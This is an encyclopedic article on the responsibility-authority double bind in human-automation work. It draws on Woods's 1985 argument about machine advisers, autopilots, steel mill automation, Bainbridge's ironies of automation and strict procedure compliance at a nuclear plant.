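# The responsibility-authority double bind: answering for tasks that a machine carries out

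## What authority, responsibility and a double bind are

In a responsibility-authority double bind, a person answers for the outcome of a task but lacks the practical power to shape how it goes, so others can fault them whatever they do. That power has usually passed to a machine, a set of written instructions or another person. The term entered research on human-automation interaction in 1985, when David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh, warned in *Cognitive Technologies* of the danger in computer programs that hand their users ready-made solutions. Many of the later examples come from the cockpit, which was not his subject.

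The captain of an airliner is cleared to descend to 10,000 feet. She enters the altitude, and the autopilot lowers the nose, holds the speed and levels off. If the aircraft sinks through 10,000 feet into the path of another, the regulator will still hold her to account, even though her hands were not on the controls. In the United States, the federal rule *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes that pilot "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. *The Pilot in Command and the FARs*, a law review article by Speciale and Venhuizen on the Federal Aviation Regulations, asks who the pilot in command is when more than one pilot occupies the cockpit, and finds that the regulations often do not settle such questions.

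Responsibility here means accountability to an organisation, a regulator or a court for the outcome of a task, and the captain has it. Authority to execute means being the agent, human or machine, assigned to carry out the task. For the descent, that agent is the autopilot. This is a mismatch, because one agent executes the task and another is responsible for its outcome. The captain can override the autopilot, which means rejecting its action and substituting her own, by disconnecting it and flying by hand. She is not in a double bind if she also has effective authority, the practical power to take the action she judges necessary, including stopping another agent. She has this power as long as she can see that the aircraft is not levelling off and has time to act.

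### Two meanings of authority

The literature uses "authority" in two senses. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) use it to mean practitioners' power to take the actions they see as necessary. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, define it as "the requirement for an agent to execute a task", which lets their computer simulation automatically detect every mismatch between authority and responsibility in an air traffic operation. When an autopilot is flying a descent, the captain has authority in the first sense, because she can stop the descent, but not in the second, because the autopilot is executing the task.

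Woods's 1985 paper described a machine that works out the solution while a person answers for the result, so Ijtsma and colleagues are partly right to credit it with first identifying mismatches between authority and responsibility. But Woods was worried about whether a user who has the authority to override the machine "in principle" also has it in practice. Counting mismatches can't settle this, because the count would be the same whether or not a captain had a working disconnect button.

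Confusion between the two senses also contributes to a dispute about who should have final authority. Charles Billings, who developed a philosophy of human-centred cockpit automation, started from the premise that people who are to remain responsible for safe operation must keep effective authority, and Woods and colleagues quote this with approval. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) object to the common demand that the human must have final authority over the automation. They consider a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. Suppose the car's computer detects the danger with probability p and, independently, the driver's inaction with probability q, and the driver acts on a warning with probability r. A warning then prevents the crash with probability pqr, while automatic braking prevents it with probability pq, which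 can never be lower. With illustrative values of 0.95 for p and q and 0.8 for r, a warning prevents the crash 72% of the time and automatic braking 90%. A false alarm does more harm with automatic braking, because the car behind may hit the braking car, but Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that a machine must sometimes take over without being asked.

Inagaki and Sheridan use "authority" to mean control at a given moment, which is close to authority to execute. Billings's premise concerns effective authority, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. One system that Inagaki and Sheridan analyse stiffens the steering wheel when the driver starts to change lanes in front of a faster car. The driver can overcome this by pushing harder, and so still has effective authority even though the machine has intervened. The two positions do conflict over a stricter version, in which the car ignores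 the driver's steering for a while, because the driver can then do nothing if the computer has misread the traffic.

### Three meanings of responsibility

"Responsible" also has several meanings. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, separate role responsibility, the duties that come with a position, from causal responsibility, the share of an outcome that a person's contribution determined. They treat legal and moral responsibility as further kinds. The captain is responsible in the sense of being accountable, which rests on her role and has legal force. Her causal responsibility may be different. If the autopilot would have levelled off safely whatever she did in that minute, she contributed almost nothing to the outcome, but her duties and liability did not change.

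Douer and Meyer give the double bind as one of three reasons for this gap between role and cause. In a double bind, an operator has a duty but no authority to control the process that leads to the outcome. The other two reasons are that a machine may be too opaque for the operator to use the authority he has, and that chance may outweigh anything he does. This division depends on treating authority as something that an organisation defines and grants beforehand. On that reading, Woods's user, who is formally allowed to override the machine but can hardly do so in practice, is not in a double bind. It seems better to say that he is, because a permission he cannot use gives him no more control over the outcome and makes him easier to blame.

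A machine can be given authority to carry out a task because this requires only the ability to do it. Responsibility requires someone whom a regulator can fine, a court can punish or an employer can dismiss. An autopilot can't be penalised in these ways, so people remain accountable for what it does. According to Douer and Meyer, this has usually meant the user, although manufacturers can also be accountable, for instance if they failed to install proper safeguards. By contrast, Woods observed that someone who refers a problem to a human specialist generally passes on both the authority and the responsibility.

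### From a mismatch to a double bind

From one person's point of view, executing and answering combine in four ways.

| | The person answers | Someone else answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person executes | A driver steers her own car and answers for how she drives. | An apprentice wires a kitchen, and the licensed electrician who signs it off answers for the wiring. |
| Another agent executes | A driver sets the cruise control, and she pays the fine if the car speeds. | A passenger takes a taxi, and the taxi driver both drives and answers. |

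The kitchen and the cruise control are mismatches, but there is nothing wrong with either. Head chefs and ward managers routinely answer for work that others do. The electrician in the table can test the circuits, send the apprentice back to redo them or refuse to sign. But the plasterer might close the walls before the inspection, and the firm might dock the electrician's pay for any delay. If he then signs and the wiring fails, he loses his licence. If he has the walls opened and the wiring is sound, he loses pay for the delay. This turns ordinary delegation into a double bind, because he can no longer judge the work, can stop it only by giving up pay he can hardly afford to lose, and can be at fault whichever he chooses.

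A double bind requires both a lack of power and exposure to blame. A taxi passenger has little power over the driving, but nobody blames her for it. Woods and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which an anaesthetist finds a hint of trouble in a patient's condition before an operation. Further tests would delay the surgeons, perhaps for nothing, and going ahead without them might reduce the patient's margin of safety. The anaesthetist could be blamed in hindsight for either choice, but has the power to order the tests. Woods and colleagues class this case as a goal conflict, which they discuss separately from double binds.

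When a machine recommends a diagnosis, the practitioner can be wrong in three ways. He can reject a solution that turns out to be correct, accept one that turns out to be inadequate, or rightly distrust the machine and then fail to solve the problem himself. Which mistake he has made becomes clear only afterwards. Every available choice can therefore lead to blame, although it doesn't always. Most aircraft descents, for example, end well, and nobody asks the captain why she left the autopilot on.

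She comes closer to a double bind as she becomes less able to judge what the autopilot is doing. Suppose the aircraft is descending faster than she expects, the display does not show which target the autopilot is following, and she has a few seconds to decide. The disconnect button works, and the regulation still makes her the final authority. She can be blamed for interfering needlessly if she takes over and spoils a correct descent, or for failing to monitor if she waits and the descent was wrong. Lack of time alone can create much of this bind. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt the wisdom of blaming a person who had almost no time to decide and act, merely because "every authority was given" to that person. A similar bind can arise without a machine. Woods and colleagues report from a nuclear power plant that a rule requiring workers to follow written procedures to the letter has the same effect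 when the procedures turn out to be incomplete.

### Bateson's double bind

The phrase "double bind" was used in psychiatry before it was applied to automation. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, with Don Jackson, Jay Haley and John Weakland, introduced it in a 1956 paper on schizophrenia, reprinted in Bateson's *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). They meant a situation in which a person "can't win" whatever he does, and they set strict conditions for it. Two or more people take part, one of them the victim, and the experience recurs until the victim comes to expect it. One command requires or forbids something under threat of punishment. A second contradicts the first at a more abstract level (for example, "Do not see this as punishment"), often through tone or gesture. A third forbids the victim to leave. The victim is also unable to comment on the contradiction. Their illustration was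 a Zen master who holds a stick over a pupil's head and promises to strike if the pupil calls the stick real, calls it unreal, or says nothing.

The four men suggested that a person caught in such a relationship may develop schizophrenic symptoms. Writers in other fields soon took up the term. Visser (2003), in *Gregory Bateson on Deutero-Learning and Double Bind*, traces its use in organisation and policy studies, where its meaning became more diverse and writers tended to treat a double bind as one individual's state of mind rather than, as Bateson had, a pattern of interaction between people.

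The responsibility-authority version fits the original double bind loosely. It keeps the central idea that any response may bring punishment, and an operator in the middle of a shift cannot easily walk away. It does not require a close relationship or repeated experience, since a single bad shift is enough. A second, contradictory command is at most implicit, as when a job description puts an operator in charge of a process that leaves her nothing to decide. She can complain about the arrangement, at least after her shift. The Zen master punishes the pupil for the answer itself, while an operator's punishment depends on the outcome. But Bateson and his co-authors remark that the pupil might take the stick away and that the master might accept this, and an operator with effective authority has a comparable way out.

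### Function allocation and supervisory control

Most mismatches between people and machines begin with a design decision called function allocation, the choice of which agent, human or machine, does which part of the work. Douer and Meyer use a four-stage scheme: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The result is often supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for the automation, watches it and steps in when needed, as in the captain's descent. How much power the supervisor keeps depends heavily on which stages are automated. If the machine only carries out the action, she can check the result against her own reading of the situation. If it also gathers and analyses the information, she may have to approve decisions on evidence she cannot evaluate independently. Douer and Meyer warn that putting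 a human into the loop does not by itself give that human a meaningful role.

Designers can overlook the problem because function allocation methods have typically covered who executes a task but not who answers for it, as Ijtsma and colleagues point out. When another agent executes the task, the responsible person must watch and check that agent, but this work is missing from the planned taskload (the number or total duration of actions that an arrangement demands of an agent). Woods wanted designers to start instead with the joint cognitive system, the person and the machine treated as one unit, and to focus on their combined performance.

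## How machine advice takes over a decision: Woods's 1985 argument

Woods published *Cognitive Technologies* in *AI Magazine*, so he was addressing people who built the kind of program he criticised. Many of them worked on expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists to a problem such as choosing a drug or finding a fault in a machine. Woods imagined a "hypothetical computer consultant" rather than testing a real one, and worked out what kind of partnership it would form with its user. He left readers to judge how closely it resembled the programs of the day, but noted that developers had built expert systems on this plan and that commercial pressure was pushing others to do the same.

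### A session with the computer consultant

The consultant's designers want a machine that solves problems on its own, and they judge it by whether its solutions are usually correct. Woods's example of this standard is a 1979 evaluation of a computer that selected antimicrobial drugs. The designers treat how people will work with the machine as a secondary question.

Suppose a doctor uses such a machine to decide how to treat a patient with a fever. She starts the session, but the machine controls which data she gathers. It might prompt her for the patient's temperature, a blood test, and a list of allergies, in that order, before displaying a solution. She may be able to ask for an explanation, which is usually a justification of the answer. She can act on the solution or override it.

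The doctor's two jobs in this session are to collect data, because the machine cannot examine a patient, and to filter out bad solutions, because the machine is sometimes wrong. Interface designers normally think about how to connect a machine to its user, but Woods observed that here they use the person to connect the machine to its environment.

In the four-stage scheme that Douer and Meyer use, the doctor acquires the information and carries out the action, while the computer consultant does the analysis and makes the decision. A person can therefore lose effective authority while performing every physical step herself. By contrast, when an autopilot flies a descent, the captain decides on the altitude and the machine moves the controls.

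The machine's control of the session also limits what she can contribute. If she suspects a drug reaction and the machine never prompts for the patient's recent prescriptions, she has nowhere to enter her suspicion. Woods cited earlier human factors research, including a study of job stress among people who worked at video displays, as evidence that this kind of control can harm both the user and the whole system's performance.

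Developers of medical programs already knew that accuracy did not guarantee acceptance, but they tended to see resistance as a problem with the user. Langlotz and Shortliffe, whom Woods quotes, proposed adding other useful functions to the same computer, such as data entry forms and standard reports. Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber suggested letting physicians enter the facts they considered important "even if they are not used internally". A doctor who used that feature would believe she had contributed to the solution when she had not. Woods thought that users' resistance was very often a symptom of a problem with the "cognitive coupling" between person and machine, such as the machine's control of the session. If so, extra features and better persuasion would not fix the underlying problem.

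### Working out what the machine has advised

According to Woods, real programs typically gave the user a set of possible diagnoses, each with a confidence value, rather than one clear solution. The user then had to work out which diagnosis to act on. Picking the one with the highest value can be a bad choice, even though it is the obvious one.

Suppose the doctor's screen shows a probability of 0.6 for a viral infection that will clear up by itself and 0.3 for a bacterial infection that can kill. Suppose also that leaving the bacterial infection untreated does 100 units of harm, and giving unnecessary antibiotics does 5. If *p* is the probability of the bacterial infection, she should give antibiotics whenever 100*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 5%. At 30%, she should clearly treat, even though the machine ranks the viral infection first.

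This calculation works only if 0.3 is a probability. Woods warned that the programs' methods usually produced ordinal values, which rank the possibilities but do not show how far apart they are. But programs often presented these values as if the distances between them were meaningful. If 0.3 means only that the bacterial infection ranked second, its true probability could be 30% or 3%, which would require opposite treatments.

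The doctor therefore has to make a difficult decision herself, using numbers that may mislead her, even though the system's designers thought they had automated that decision. It may also be unclear afterwards whether she followed the machine. If she gives antibiotics, she has rejected its top diagnosis but acted on its second.

### Why the authority to override fails in practice

Woods pointed out that the doctor's only practical options are to accept the machine's solution or reject it, so her authority to override may exist only in principle. She cannot steer the analysis as it runs or correct the one step she disagrees with. Woods saw a "great danger" that users in this position would settle into one of two habits.

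Some users would always reject the machine's output, perhaps by finding or creating reasons to call it unreliable. A doctor who does this keeps control of the decision she answers for, but gets no benefit from the machine even when it is right. Other users would never override the machine, because the consequences to them of a mistaken override would be too serious. A doctor who does this no longer makes the decision, though she still signs the prescription.

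The doctor can judge each solution on its merits only if she has some way to tell good ones from bad ones. Without one, each solution looks much like the last, so she will treat them all the same way. She will accept them all if she mainly fears having to explain why she ignored an expert machine, or reject them all if she mainly fears harming a patient by following a machine she distrusts.

Woods wrote that "very little is known" about how well people can tell the machine's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. He suggested studying this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell the two apart from the amount of evidence they require before rejecting a solution. He wondered whether users could rely on surface cues, such as an output that looks strange for that type of problem, or on their experience of situations in which the machine usually fails.

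Woods also gave reasons to expect that people's ability to recognise a bad solution would decline. It takes some expertise, which people gain and keep by solving problems themselves. A doctor who practised for twenty years before the machine arrived may be able to filter its output, but it is less clear how her successor, who has always used the machine, would learn to do so.

Better explanations might help, but some companies had reasons not to provide them. Woods had seen developers of commercial systems worry that competitors could learn how a program worked by collecting its explanations, which often consisted of the chain of rules behind each solution. Other developers feared that good explanations would make users so skilled at diagnosis that they could leave and compete with the company. In both cases, the company gains by keeping the user ignorant, while the user answers for a wrong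 diagnosis.

The doctor can also work out her own solution and then compare it with the machine's. If the two agree, she can be more confident, though the machine has saved her no work. If they disagree, she knows that at least one is wrong but not which, and she again has to choose between accepting and rejecting the machine's solution. Woods called this arrangement redundant, because person and machine both do the same job. He left open whether it would be more reliable than a diverse arrangement, in which each contributes something different.

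Woods's most concrete example comes from integrated circuit design. In a passage he quotes from a 1984 book chapter, Finegold describes an experienced engineer who must either do all the work himself or leave it all to a program. The program may finish with five wires unconnected, and the engineer is then supposed to fix the problem. He does not know why the program placed the components as it did, or why it could not connect the last wires, so he has to rethink the whole design from the beginning. He is free to override the program, but he does not understand its design well enough to do so with less work than starting again.

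### How a human specialist differs

People relied on experts long before computers, without obviously falling into a double bind. Woods noted that a specialist who takes on a case, such as a cardiologist, typically acts as the main problem solver. In that role, the specialist takes on both the authority and the responsibility.

Woods distinguished two ideas of what a consultant is. One is someone called in to solve a problem beyond the skill of the person who has it. The other is a source of information for a person who remains in charge, as a staff member is for a manager. Both arrangements are coherent because whoever makes the decision is responsible for it, whether that is the cardiologist called in to solve the problem or the manager informed by her staff. The computer consultant solves the problem as the cardiologist would, but the doctor remains responsible as if it had only supplied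 information.

The contrast is less sharp in real hospitals, where a specialist may only write a recommendation in the patient's notes and leave the ward doctor to decide. Woods allowed for such exceptions by saying that people "generally" pass on authority and responsibility together. Even then, the ward doctor has two advantages over a doctor using the hypothetical machine consultant. The ward doctor can phone the specialist, mention something the specialist did not know and ask whether it changes the recommendation, and the specialist can be at fault for careless advice.

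Human advisers can also dominate a conversation. Woods drew on two 1980 studies by Alty and Coombs of how advisers helped university computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific information, thought about it and announced a solution, with little explanation of how he had reached it. This usually solved the immediate problem, but often not the one the user really had. In the more successful sessions, the user and the adviser shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

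These results suggest that much of the trouble comes from who controls the session, and would occur with a human adviser too. They are weaker evidence about the double bind itself, because they concern the quality of the help and not who answered for the results. They support Woods's claim that a good adviser must do more than supply a correct solution. He recommended systems that criticise a user's plan or help her see the problem more clearly.

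### Three ways of being wrong about advice

Nine years later, Woods and colleagues put the point more strongly in *Behind Human Error*. They wrote that the machine takes over effective authority by controlling how the problem is solved, even if its solution is "disguised as only 'advice'".

A practitioner can be wrong about such advice in three ways. The easiest to overlook is rightly distrusting the machine but then failing to solve the problem without it. In an invented example, two doctors each treat 100 patients using a machine that recommends the right treatment 90% of the time. One doctor accepts every recommendation. The other checks each one and catches six of the ten wrong ones, but she also rejects five correct ones and treats those patients wrongly. She finds the right treatment for three of the six patients whose wrong recommendations she catches.

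| How the doctor is found wrong | Accepts every solution | Checks each solution |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a correct solution | 0 | 5 |
| Accepts a wrong solution | 10 | 4 |
| Rejects a wrong solution but finds no better one | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 12 |

The careful doctor catches most of the machine's errors and still does worse than the one who accepts all its advice. If she had found the right treatment for all six patients, her total would have been nine, and checking would have been worthwhile. So how much her power to override helps depends partly on whether she can solve the problem herself, and using the machine gives her little practice at that. This fits Woods's warning that a person and a machine working together in this way may perform worse than the machine alone.

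Developers usually called a machine good enough if it was correct more often than the practitioners who would use it. If a machine meets that standard, the best policy for patients could be for doctors to always accept its advice. Woods objected that a well-designed combination of person and machine should perform better than either alone. Whether it does depends on the task and on how good the machine is.

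The double bind remains even if always accepting the machine's solution is the best policy, because the first doctor is still responsible for ten patients who receive the wrong treatment. An investigator who looks at one of these patients will know how the case ended and may find signs that the doctor should have noticed, but will not see the ninety patients for whom the same policy worked. A more accurate machine would mean fewer such investigations, but it would also give the doctor less reason to intervene and less practice at doing so. She could escape the bind if the hospital agreed to judge her by her policy rather than by individual outcomes, or if someone else took responsibility for the machine's solutions.

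### Technicians who used an expert system

Woods's consultant was imaginary, so it matters whether real users had the same trouble. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults. The machine was meant to solve the problem itself, using data the technicians supplied.

Woods and colleagues summarise the findings in *Behind Human Error* and report that this division of work was very brittle. It broke down easily when the task was complicated by situations new to the machine, special conditions, mistakes in following its instructions or bugs in the program. Any of these can undermine a diagnosis even if the program's rules are sound. Suppose a technician measures the voltage at the wrong point and enters the result. The program will then work from a false reading, and each further test it requests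 may lead away from the fault. A technician who only supplies readings has little chance of noticing, but one who keeps his own idea of what might be wrong can see that the tests have stopped making sense and repeat the measurement.

The arrangement therefore works well only if users take an active part in the diagnosis, although its designers gave them a passive role. The designers may not notice this, because users' corrections make the machine look more capable than it is.

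A small study of one expert system can show that this kind of breakdown happens outside a thought experiment and what it looks like, but not how common it is. With only one system, it is also hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the machine's control of the session and how much from the limits of that particular program. Woods helped carry out the study, so it is not an independent test of his argument. Its main finding concerns whether people and machines can cope with complications, not whether anyone blamed the technicians afterwards.

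Woods and colleagues were fairly cautious about the evidence, describing the research on splitting responsibility from authority as "limited but consistent". They discussed only two studies in detail, the study of technicians and Hirschhorn's research on strict written procedures at a nuclear power plant, which involved no advising machine. The similar difficulties in such different settings give the theory some support, but two cases cannot establish how often a double bind arises or how much damage it does.

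### Where the idea came from

Woods's 1985 paper described the double bind before he did the research on airline cockpits for which he became well known. From 1979 to 1988 he worked at Westinghouse, where he helped to improve the displays and controls in power plant control rooms. His studies of pilots and cockpit automation with Nadine Sarter date from 1992 onwards, after he had moved to Ohio State University.

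Woods cites two earlier works in which researchers had already seen the double bind, neither of them about aircraft. He cites a 1980 chapter by Fitter and Sime, "Responsibility and shared decision making", for decision aids that offered solutions without using artificial intelligence, but he does not describe the aids, their users or what went wrong. He also credits Fitter and Sime with the idea of cognitive coupling. The other work is a 1976 report on a steel mill run by the Dutch company Hoogovens, where increased automation had turned operators into supervisors without giving them enough support in that role.

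The paper's only direct evidence for the double bind is two citations in one sentence. The rest of the case is reasoning about the imaginary consultant. Woods's contribution was to name the problem and explain why a machine that offers solutions would tend to produce it.

Woods uses aviation research to discuss lost skills and the supervision of automation, but he does not present any of it as a case of the double bind. He refers to Wiener and Curry's 1980 article on the promises and pitfalls of flight-deck automation as a starting point for thinking about automated decisions. He also cites research on how people detect failures in aircraft controls when he asks whether keeping a person actively involved helps her manage faults.

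His next publication on the subject, aimed at industrial plants, was a chapter in Hollnagel, Mancini and Woods's *Intelligent Decision Support in Process Environments* (1986), the proceedings of a NATO institute held in San Miniato, Italy, in September 1985. When Woods and colleagues explain in *Behind Human Error* how computers can create double binds, they cite this chapter and the study of technicians, not the 1985 paper. Sarter co-wrote the book, which contains many examples from aviation, but neither of the two investigations it describes under the heading of double binds took place in a cockpit.

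The book connects that discussion to aviation once, by quoting Billings's premise about effective authority. The premise states as a rule for designers what Woods had presented as a danger. A reader who met the two ideas together could easily conclude that both came from aviation.

*Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's report to NASA on a Georgia Tech project that ran from 2006 to 2010, applies Woods's term to pilots. The project examined how to divide work between pilots and automation as an airliner approaches an airport. Johnson credits the double bind to Woods's 1985 paper and describes it as a situation in which people may lack the capability and resources to judge what the automation is doing and step in. Pilots without the knowledge or time to check the automation may end up following its output exactly, much like the user in Woods's paper who never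 overrides the machine.

Johnson also connects the problem to trust. A pilot who cannot properly oversee the automation must decide how far to trust it without a sound basis. He may trust it too much or too little, and others are likely to call either result human error, even though it began with the way designers divided the work. These two mistakes correspond roughly to the habits Woods predicted, never overriding the machine and always rejecting its advice.

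But Johnson proposes a different way to avoid the double bind, in which the agent responsible for a task ideally also has the authority to execute it. Taken literally, this would count against every descent on autopilot, even one that the captain understands and can stop at any moment. Johnson adds that people need the resources to oversee the automation and override it if necessary, which is closer to Woods's concern. Ijtsma and colleagues kept the part about execution when they set out to count mismatches between responsibility and authority. Such a count could easily miss Woods's doctor, because she gives the treatment herself. A simulation would register a mismatch only if it listed the diagnosis as a separate task.

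## How automation and written procedures bound operators in process control

The steel mill in Woods's paper was Hoogovens's No. 2 hot strip mill in the Netherlands. A hot strip mill rolls heated slabs of steel into long, thin strip. Running one is an example of process control, the operation of plants that make products such as steel, chemicals or electricity. Operators in these industries could lose effective authority to automatic controls and to written procedures, and still have to answer for what the plant did.

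### The Hoogovens evaluation

Van den Ende (1995), in a history of process control at Hoogovens, writes that the company's staff controlled steelmaking by intuition before the Second World War. After the war, the steel market changed and the technology grew more complex, so the company needed more calculation. It used special slide rules and built several analogue computers before it turned to digital ones.

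British Steel and Hoogovens issued their human factors evaluation of the strip mill in 1976. Woods cites it for the double bind, but also to support his claim that machine control harms performance and to ask how operators keep the skill to take over when the automation breaks down. The National Academies' *Human-System Interface Design*, a chapter by a panel on research needs in nuclear power, adds that productivity fell after the mill changed from manual to supervisory control without support for the new demands on operators. This is harder to dismiss than workers' complaints, because the owners presumably automated the mill to raise productivity.

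Neither of these very short accounts covers which decisions the computers took over, how the evaluators measured productivity, or what happened to an operator when the strip came out badly. Woods implies that the operators still answered for the mill's output, since he counts the case as a double bind, but he gives no details. The panel cites other work by Woods several times in the same chapter, so its account may not be independent of his. The Hoogovens case is therefore reasonable evidence that a mill can perform worse when its operators become supervisors without support, but much weaker evidence about responsibility and blame.

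### Overriding the computer in a roughing mill

*Dependable Red Hot Action* (Clarke, Hughes and colleagues, 2003), a later field study of operators on all three daily shifts in a steel plant's roughing mill, describes more fully what a mill operator controls. The mill rolls slabs at around 1,250°C back and forth until they are thin enough for the finishing mill. A computer calculates the sequence of passes and sets the gap between the rollers. The operator uses hand and foot controls to turn each slab and feed it in squarely, and he can switch to manual and set the gap himself.

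Many of the more experienced operators regularly took over from the computer for the last few passes of a job. A partly rolled slab sometimes curls into a U or W shape, and clearing it takes heavy manual labour. The operators thought the computer made this more likely because it took four or five passes at the end of a job when they could finish in two.

They also overrode the computer when a slab arrived with a heat crack along one side. If the operator follows the computer's instructions, the crack ends up along the side of the rolled plate and ruins every smaller plate cut from it. If he rolls the slab the other way, the crack ends up at one end, which goes to waste anyway. But he may have to justify this afterwards. One operator said, "they'll say … why did you roll it that way".

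These operators had effective authority because they could see the steel, knew what the computer was likely to get wrong, and had manual controls that worked. How much power such controls give an operator depends on what he knows. Novices had the same controls but followed the schedule rigidly, which could cause problems in the finishing mill. Clarke and colleagues found operators of intermediate skill in some ways the most troublesome, because they were willing to override the computer but occasionally lacked the skill to do better.

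Managers could see which slabs were in the furnace and in what order they might appear, but even expert operators lacked this information and had to deal with whatever arrived. Operators also heard little about the quality of the finished plates, which must have made it hard to learn whether an override had helped.

An operator who took manual control of one machine still did not control the rest of the line. One operator switched to manual because his screen had stopped updating, and explained, "I don't trust it now because I don't know what it's doing". The furnace then sent him no more slabs, because the computer's record still showed the previous slab at its starting thickness.

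The study was brief and covered one mill, where most failures caused waste and delay rather than danger. It shows how operators used their power to override but includes little about who took the blame when an override went wrong.

### Bainbridge's impossible task

A working manual switch may be of little use even to a conscientious operator. The psychologist Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about process industries. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator must usually also monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced.

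Bainbridge's central argument was that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it can make certain decisions better than the operator can, working faster, taking more variables into account and applying more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check, as the process runs, that the computer is following its rules correctly. He can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make these decisions, it is not clear how he can use it to tell which of them to accept.

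Suppose a computer adjusts forty valves to keep a chemical reactor on a planned temperature curve, and the operator sees it open a cooling valve earlier than he would have. This could be a fault or the right response to a combination of readings he has not taken in. The plant may need the computer because operators cannot assess the readings fast enough, so he may not be able to tell which it is in time to act.

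The argument applies more strongly to some automated tasks than to others. People can often recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one, as when a mill operator sees a slab start to curl. Monitoring becomes impossible when the operator has no such independent sign of failure, or when the sign comes too late. Automatic control can hide these signs. If a pipe slowly blocks, the controller may compensate by opening a valve further, so the flow looks normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

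Designers can also accidentally remove cues that operators use. The National Academies panel describes mechanical counters in nuclear control rooms that clicked whenever an automatically controlled device changed position. The clicks weren't intended as a signal, but operators listened to them to follow the automatic controller. Operators also relied on the fixed positions of alarm tiles on the wall. When designers replaced the tiles with chronological lists on a computer, operators lost that spatial pattern, and at least one power station went back to the tiles.

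An operator who does notice a failure still has to take over. Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust a control and when. An out-of-practice operator may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. He then has trouble telling whether the original fault or his own actions are causing the swings.

The operator also needs to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, so he is least prepared when the process is likely to need unusual actions.

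Having operators do the computer's job alongside it is not a reliable solution. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still worked out the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Woods left open whether a person and a machine that both solve the same problem are more reliable together, but in Ephrath's study they were not.

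Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant whose operators would turn off the automatic control at night and run the process by hand unless managers stayed on site. She doesn't name the plant or give the operators' reasons. She connects the case with the importance of skill, since a skilled operator knows he can take over if he has to. Without that skill, she wrote, the job is "very boring but very responsible", and it offers no chance to acquire the abilities needed to handle the responsibility.

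If she was right about the motive, the operators were keeping up their effective authority by practising when nobody was there to stop them. They may also have been bored or have distrusted the controller. Whatever their motive, they could easily take control but evidently did not have their managers' approval, whereas the doctor in Woods's example has permission to override the machine but can hardly use it. If a batch had gone wrong under manual control at night, the operators would have found it hard to defend themselves.

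Bainbridge wrote about what operators are able to do and said little about blame. Her argument gives another reason why operators' formal authority can become useless over time, even if the organisation never withdraws it and the controls still work.

### Verbatim compliance after Three Mile Island

Instructions can take away an operator's effective authority even without automation. Someone else has worked out the response beforehand, and the operator carries it out and answers for the result. Bainbridge thought operating procedures alone were inadequate for unfamiliar events because they cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to notice when they do not fit and fill in what is missing. She found it "ironic to train operators in following instructions" and then put them in the plant to provide intelligence.

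The American nuclear industry moved towards stricter procedures after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to write detailed and comprehensive work procedures. Managers at one nuclear plant went further and required staff to follow all of them word for word. Hirschhorn studied the consequences in research published in 1993, which Woods and colleagues summarise.

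The procedures sometimes contradicted each other, and they inevitably left out situations their writers had not foreseen. Suppose a mechanic finds that one step does not suit the pump he is repairing. If the repair fails, he answers for a poor job whether or not he followed the step, and if he changed it, he also answers for breaking the rule. He could wait for formal permission, but if everyone did this whenever a step looked wrong, the plant would get much less work done, and the workers were accountable for lost productivity too.

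Hirschhorn noted that operators, mechanics and technicians were licensed professionals whom the authorities could fine individually for errors, but who were unsure how much freedom they had to act. He found that both these workers and their supervisors felt accountable for things "they can neither influence nor control".

Workers could ask for a change to a faulty procedure, but the process was cumbersome and slow. Woods and colleagues were not surprised, since managers who granted changes easily might have seemed to undermine their own policy. Verbatim compliance would be a small burden if a mechanic could get a bad step corrected within the hour, but if the correction takes weeks and the pump has to run tonight, he has no approved way to do the job properly.

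The workers responded with what Hirschhorn called a "covert work system", which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". This kept the plant working and left the official policy intact, but it put the workers at greater risk because a manager who benefits from an unofficial shortcut can still disown it if it fails. Hidden workarounds also make it harder for procedure writers to find out which steps need correcting.

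Hirschhorn's study provides the clearest case of a double bind in process control because it documents the duty, the missing authority and the threat of punishment together. But it covers only one plant, and in their summary of it, Woods and colleagues do not report how often anyone paid a fine or whether the plant became safer or more dangerous under the policy.

### Two opposite errors in following procedures

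A 1987 report by Woods and others examined how nuclear operators used paper instructions in simulated and real accidents. The operators had two kinds of problems. Some kept following the instructions by rote after changed circumstances had made them unsuitable. Others correctly saw that the standard response would not work but adapted it badly, for example by missing a side effect.

A procedure might require an operator to refill a cooling tank through a valve when the pipe beyond that valve has broken. If he opens the valve, the water runs out through the break, which is an error of rote persistence. Refilling the tank from another supply could use up water that an emergency pump needs, and he would then have made an error of failed adaptation.

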